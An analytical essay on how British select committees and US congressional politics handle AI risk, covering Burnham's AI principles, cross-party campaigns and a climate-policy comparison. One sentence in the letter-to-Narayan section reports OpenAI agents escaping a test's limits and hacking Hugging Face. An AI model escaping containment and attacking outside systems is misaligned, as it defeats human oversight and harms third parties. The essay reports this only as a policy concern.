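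The science committee outlasted the department it was set up to scrutinise. Onwurah was still signing letters as its chair on 4 September, and she took part in the Liaison Committee's hearing on 30 November. The science committee's longer-term position is less clear, because the House has appointed Byrne's committee to examine the merged department, including its work on science. For now, both chairs are questioning the same minister about AI.

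A committee can act without waiting for an inquiry. In her letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), Onwurah asked about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

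Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, whose warning about deadly models the science committee had quoted in 2023. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards existed. Publicity is one of the few sanctions a committee has, and she told Narayan that she intended to publish the reply, which was due within two weeks.

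### Burnham at the Liaison Committee

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham made his first appearance as Prime Minister before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons select committees. The previous Friday, attackers had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions' systems, and Burnham confirmed that they had used AI tools. Payments to claimants continued and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data, but people could not make new claims online.

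Before anyone asked about AI policy, Burnham told the chair that he had something significant to say about it. Byrne then asked about companies that were using AI to improve AI without human involvement. Burnham replied that humans had to remain in control of the technology, and set out four principles:

1. People should be able to control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
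2. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI should be a force for good, with the models in the hands of good actors and out of reach of bad ones.

Byrne told him that these echoed many of the principles in the business committee's report, published twelve days earlier. Byrne (2026) put it more strongly when he posted the transcript that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, writing that the report had set out many of the principles the Prime Minister "picked up". The two do overlap, as the committee had also called for independent verification, incident reporting and better control over models, including those that developers release irreversibly.

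But Burnham gave a different account of where his principles came from. AISI had written to him the day before, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The institute was highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. When Byrne mentioned the committee's report, Burnham described his conversations with AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene. He also credited AISI and discussions with other leaders.

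*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, supports that account. It records that Burnham spoke on the Saturday to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Burnham had decided by September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, two months before the committee proposed using the presidency to secure a global convention.

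The committee may still have contributed. Byrne had been pressing ministers since September, and officials preparing a major announcement on AI safety would probably have read a new report on the subject. Prime ministers also have little reason to credit backbenchers for ideas. But the similarities may instead have arisen because Burnham and the committee were listening to the same people. The committee had planned to hear from AISI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October, and Burnham consulted all three in November. On the available evidence, AISI and the companies are more likely than the committee to have prompted the announcement.

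Burnham said it "felt right" to start a new conversation about AI at the Liaison Committee because the subject was important, and he sent the committee a letter on AI the same day. In front of chairs from several parties, he also credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with establishing AISI, which he called a global asset. That is good evidence that concern about AI risk has survived a change of governing party, but weaker evidence that committees have influence, because Sunak's government created the institute and Labour kept it. The Lords committee had complained in 2024 that Sunak's ministers were paying too much attention to AI safety.

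Byrne welcomed the principles at the hearing but also tested them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report, and asked whether the companies would really go along with what Burnham wanted. Burnham replied that even the companies were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails. That may be true, but a company can want rules and still resist disclosing a particular piece of evidence.

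The Prime Minister's Office announced several measures that day, but not a frontier AI bill. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, while AISI would draft standards for other countries to discuss. The government also promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. That bill would help protect hospitals and power companies from AI-assisted attacks, but it would not give ministers the power to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

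The government's reply to the business committee, due in January, should show the committee's influence better than the hearing did. The committee recommended protection for whistleblowers and a legal right for the government to examine models, neither of which Burnham's principles mentioned. If ministers accept these recommendations, it will be harder to argue that they were only following AISI and the companies.

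## Is AI risk more partisan in the United States, and are committees the reason?

The US Congress has many committees that examine AI, but they work differently from British select committees. The majority party chairs every standing committee and largely decides which subjects and bills the committee considers. Republicans and Democrats on a committee have separate staff, who prepare separate briefings. On a British select committee, the same staff serve all members, and in the Commons the parties share out the chairs.

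Congressional committees also write legislation. Members amend a bill, vote on it and send it to the full House or Senate, though most bills never get that far. Agreeing with the other party is therefore riskier in Congress. A critical select committee report on AI obliges ministers to write a reply, whereas a Republican who votes for a Democrat's bill in committee may be helping to make it law, and may have to defend the vote in a primary election. British MPs amend bills in separate committees set up for the purpose, where they are much more likely to vote with their parties than they are on select committees.

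### What Republicans and Democrats have agreed on

Both chambers of Congress produced something like a select committee report in 2024. In May a Senate working group of two Democrats and two Republicans published a roadmap for AI policy. The group proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, and asked the Senate's committees to work out when developers should have to test a model before release. In December a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats published 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own sectors, much as the British government did. Neither group had the power to approve a bill, which probably made it easier for their members to agree.

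Some members of Congress have co-operated across parties on AI legislation. AllSides' *Here's Where Republicans and Democrats Agree on Artificial Intelligence* describes a June 2023 bill by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would have denied AI companies the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post. Republicans and Democrats also proposed a national commission on AI, with each party choosing ten members. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems before release, partly to assess the danger of losing control of them. The two senators had previously led a Judiciary subcommittee, Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as its senior Republican, so congressional committees can also bring opponents together.

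The most lopsided vote came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. There was less agreement than the margin suggests. The House had already passed the bill with a moratorium in it, without any Democratic votes. In the Senate, a compromise between Republicans had just collapsed, and the moratorium's supporters had little reason to keep backing it in a vote they would lose. Senators could also vote to remove it because they wanted to protect children online or disliked Washington overruling the states, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk.

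### Where the conflict lies

American policy has changed more sharply with the party in power. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That December, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulated AI and to withhold funds from them. Before the 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers, the consultancy Penta's *Both parties agree on AI, just not why* predicted that a federal override of state laws would have its best chance under a Republican Congress, while a Democratic one would probably leave AI regulation to the states.

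Much of the language in the dispute came from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by stirring up fear. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks had made the same charge against a legislative plan from Anthropic's chief executive. The Lords committee had also worried about regulatory capture in 2024 but still asked for mandatory safety tests.

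Two rival groups campaigning on AI have each supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to the other group, which wanted more regulation. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) found new alliances between parties and new splits inside them. New York's data centre moratorium, for instance, brought together the state's centrist Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, and a progressive state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, who otherwise had different approaches to AI.

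The latest bills look more partisan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals to let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, come from Democrats. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. There are exceptions. For example, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act as bipartisan. Even with control of both chambers, Democrats will need Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans to make any of these bills law.

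AI risk is more partisan in the United States than in the UK, but the difference is too small to support the argument that committees are the reason. American politicians disagree about who should regulate AI and how strictly. But many in both parties think it is dangerous, and some have proposed stronger laws than any British government has.

### Voters on both sides are worried

American voters seem less divided than their politicians. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including people who leaned towards each party, said they were more concerned. In a survey of likely voters the previous month, cited by Schneier on Security, more than 70% wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role.

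*The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported using AI frequently in early 2026. The gap became insignificant once the researchers adjusted for education, and reversed when they also adjusted for occupation and industry. The exception was fear of losing a job to AI, where education and work did not explain the difference between the parties.

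British voters may be no more united than American ones. *Is AI dividing us politically?* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Artificial Human, reports research by the National Centre for Social Research that found people on the right more open to AI and people on the left more sceptical. This casts some doubt on the idea of a depolarised Britain and a polarised America. But the British research groups people by ideology, while the Pew figures group them by party, and neither covers catastrophic risk. To compare the countries properly, a pollster would have to ask voters in both the same question about extreme risk at the same time and publish the answers by party.

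### British politicians agree outside committees too

If select committees produced Britain's agreement, one might expect politicians to cite their reports when discussing AI risk elsewhere. On 8 January 2026, thirteen peers spoke in a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. They included six Conservatives, two Labour peers, a Liberal Democrat and a Green. According to Hansard, none cited a select committee report. Several quoted the head of MI5, the heads of AI companies, or the scientists who had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

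Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the debate and asked the government to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, from being developed in the UK and to seek an international ban. He thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare, and Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, thanked it for its briefings.

Westminster Brief records a similar pattern in the Commons a month earlier. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened a debate on AI safety, thanked another campaign group, PauseAI, and called for an AI bill "as a cross-party endeavour". He also suggested a select committee devoted to AI. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, replied that existing committees were already working on the issue, and that the science secretary had promised them legislation where it was needed.

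Other speakers resisted regulating the technology itself. One MP compared doing so to regulating a wheel rather than a car. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP who had built and then shut down an AI version of himself, wanted businesses to have room to experiment.

These debates are weak evidence of what Parliament as a whole thinks. Members chose to attend, and both Westminster Hall and the Lords Grand Committee hold debates without settling them by a vote. ControlAI's campaign statement is a broader measure. It cites warnings of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 politicians had signed it by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures.

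ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts in December 2024. About three staff briefed politicians one at a time, and roughly half of those who had not already backed the cause signed after a meeting. lgonza and a co-writer belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, so their praise for its efficiency should be discounted somewhat, although the signatories' names are public.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists 44 MPs. Sorting them by the party they stood for in 2024 shows how uneven the support is:

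| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | MPs on ControlAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |

The other two MPs belong to Northern Irish parties. More than a dozen Conservative peers signed, compared with three Conservative MPs, so the party's support comes mainly from unelected members. The list is cross-party, but it includes only about 7% of the Commons.

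The signatures also make it hard to argue that committees produced the agreement. Lord Knight, who joined the Lords committee after it had called existential concerns exaggerated, signed a statement that treats extinction as a serious risk. Lord McNally, who has said that he learned from that committee's hearings, signed it too. Hearings may well have made both peers more receptive to such concerns, but the committee's agreed conclusion didn't persuade them.

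Committees can also supply ideas that come up again years later. In the January debate the Conservative Baroness Harding proposed an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led on embryo research in the 1980s, which settled what scientists should be allowed to do before they were able to do it. Three weeks later, in *Superintelligent AI*, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones (2026) pointed out that a Lords select committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years before, and that nobody had followed it. The committee seems to have slowly influenced how peers think more than it created a consensus.

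### Where the parties stand

The sharpest disagreement in Britain is often between party leaders and their own backbenchers. In September 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligence. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others, and included 15 former ministers. The government declined to support the bill.

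Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto but had not introduced them by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Narayan, the AI minister, has complained of "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

Narayan has argued that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought this overstated the law, because a developer who copies without a licence faces the risk of a civil claim from the owner, not a ban. The government now intends to seek an international agreement before any dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's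 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The Conservatives are divided over AI regulation. Their leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned in July 2026 that overregulation would keep AI companies away, and said: "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it" (quoted in Koopman, *Kemi Badenoch*, 2026). Yet Viscount Camrose, a minister for AI under Rishi Sunak, signed ControlAI's statement. Lord Colgrain accused Labour of stalling on its promised rules and leaving businesses uncertain, but Lord Ranger welcomed the government's light approach in February and said that most experts expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all (Hansard).

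The Liberal Democrats have taken a clearer position, at least in the Lords. Clement-Jones wants binding legislation and rejects Labour's policy of regulating AI at the point of use, arguing that nobody can regulate the use of a system more intelligent than the regulator. However, only one of the party's MPs is on ControlAI's list.

**The Greens** also disagree among themselves. All four MPs elected in 2024 signed, but Baroness Bennett told the Lords that there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and talked instead about power cuts and undersea cables.

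Reform UK is the biggest unknown. None of the five MPs it elected in 2024 is on ControlAI's list, and nobody from the party spoke in the Lords exchanges of 8 January or 3 February. Its absence may mean very little, since it has so few members in Parliament, but it leaves the party with no commitments on AI that would embarrass it if it campaigned against new rules.

A party dispute may already be forming. Four days after Burnham set out his principles for AI, PoliticsHome published *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

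### Agreement is easier when little is at stake

A simpler explanation for British agreement is salience, or how much voters and parties care about an issue. If few people choose a party because of its policy on frontier AI, an MP can back regulation without upsetting supporters, and a party leader gains little by opposing it. The American experience fits this. As the midterms approached, data centres, state laws and campaign money gave candidates reasons to take sides, and Trump's order on state laws gave both parties something to campaign on.

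Britain also has less to lose from regulating, because most of the leading developers are American and a strict British law would fall mainly on foreign companies. In the United States, some of the companies' biggest investors and employers are constituents of members of Congress. British politicians from several parties also dislike depending on foreign developers. Baroness Berger, the Labour peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that the UK was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, made a similar complaint in January.

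Both explanations could be true, and committees may still help at the margin, but salience better explains why the Brexit committee split. It also makes the testable prediction that the parties will begin to diverge if AI starts to take British voters' jobs or raise their electricity bills, even if committees remain unchanged.

### What happened to agreement on climate change

Climate policy shows how cross-party agreement in Britain can end. In May 2005 Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign for a binding climate law, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. According to lgonza, 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion supporting it. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with near-unanimous support.

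Opposition to climate policy later came from within the Conservative Party, one of the parties that had voted for the Act. In 2021 Conservative MPs began organising against net zero, the target of cutting the country's net emissions to zero, and about 50 were eventually known to support their group. In October 2025 Badenoch promised that a Conservative government would repeal the Act. By November 2026 she was ordering Conservative candidates to sign a "covenant" that included scrapping net zero, according to politics.co.uk (2026).

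The comparison holds in one important respect. MPs agreed on a distant goal before most people had felt the cost of reaching it, and disagreement grew once households faced decisions about boilers, cars and energy bills. Politicians who now support controls on frontier AI haven't yet had to defend a specific drawback either. If a law delayed a useful medical model or drove an employer abroad, Badenoch's warning about overregulation would be more persuasive.

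AI differs from climate change in other ways. The direct costs of frontier regulation would fall on a few companies, some of which have asked for rules, while climate policy involves getting millions of people to change what they buy. A serious AI incident could happen suddenly, and it might unite the parties or lead them to blame each other. Agreement on AI is also much more limited than agreement on climate ever was. ControlAI's statement has the support of 44 MPs, but the agreement has not produced a law.

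There is a good case for acting on early agreement even if it won't last. The Climate Change Act still requires governments to set limits on emissions, and the independent committee it created still advises them. Badenoch would have to win an election and get a repeal through Parliament to end the Act. Labour also kept the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 frontier models by January, according to the minister Lord Leong.

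But the institute has only advisory powers, as Clement-Jones points out, and no Act of Parliament behind it, so ministers could close it far more easily than they could repeal the climate law. They have already changed its name and emphasis from safety to security without legislation. Biden's administration founded its American counterpart, and Trump's kept it open but dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. A technical body can evidently survive a change of party in Washington too, without the protection of a select committee like those in Britain.
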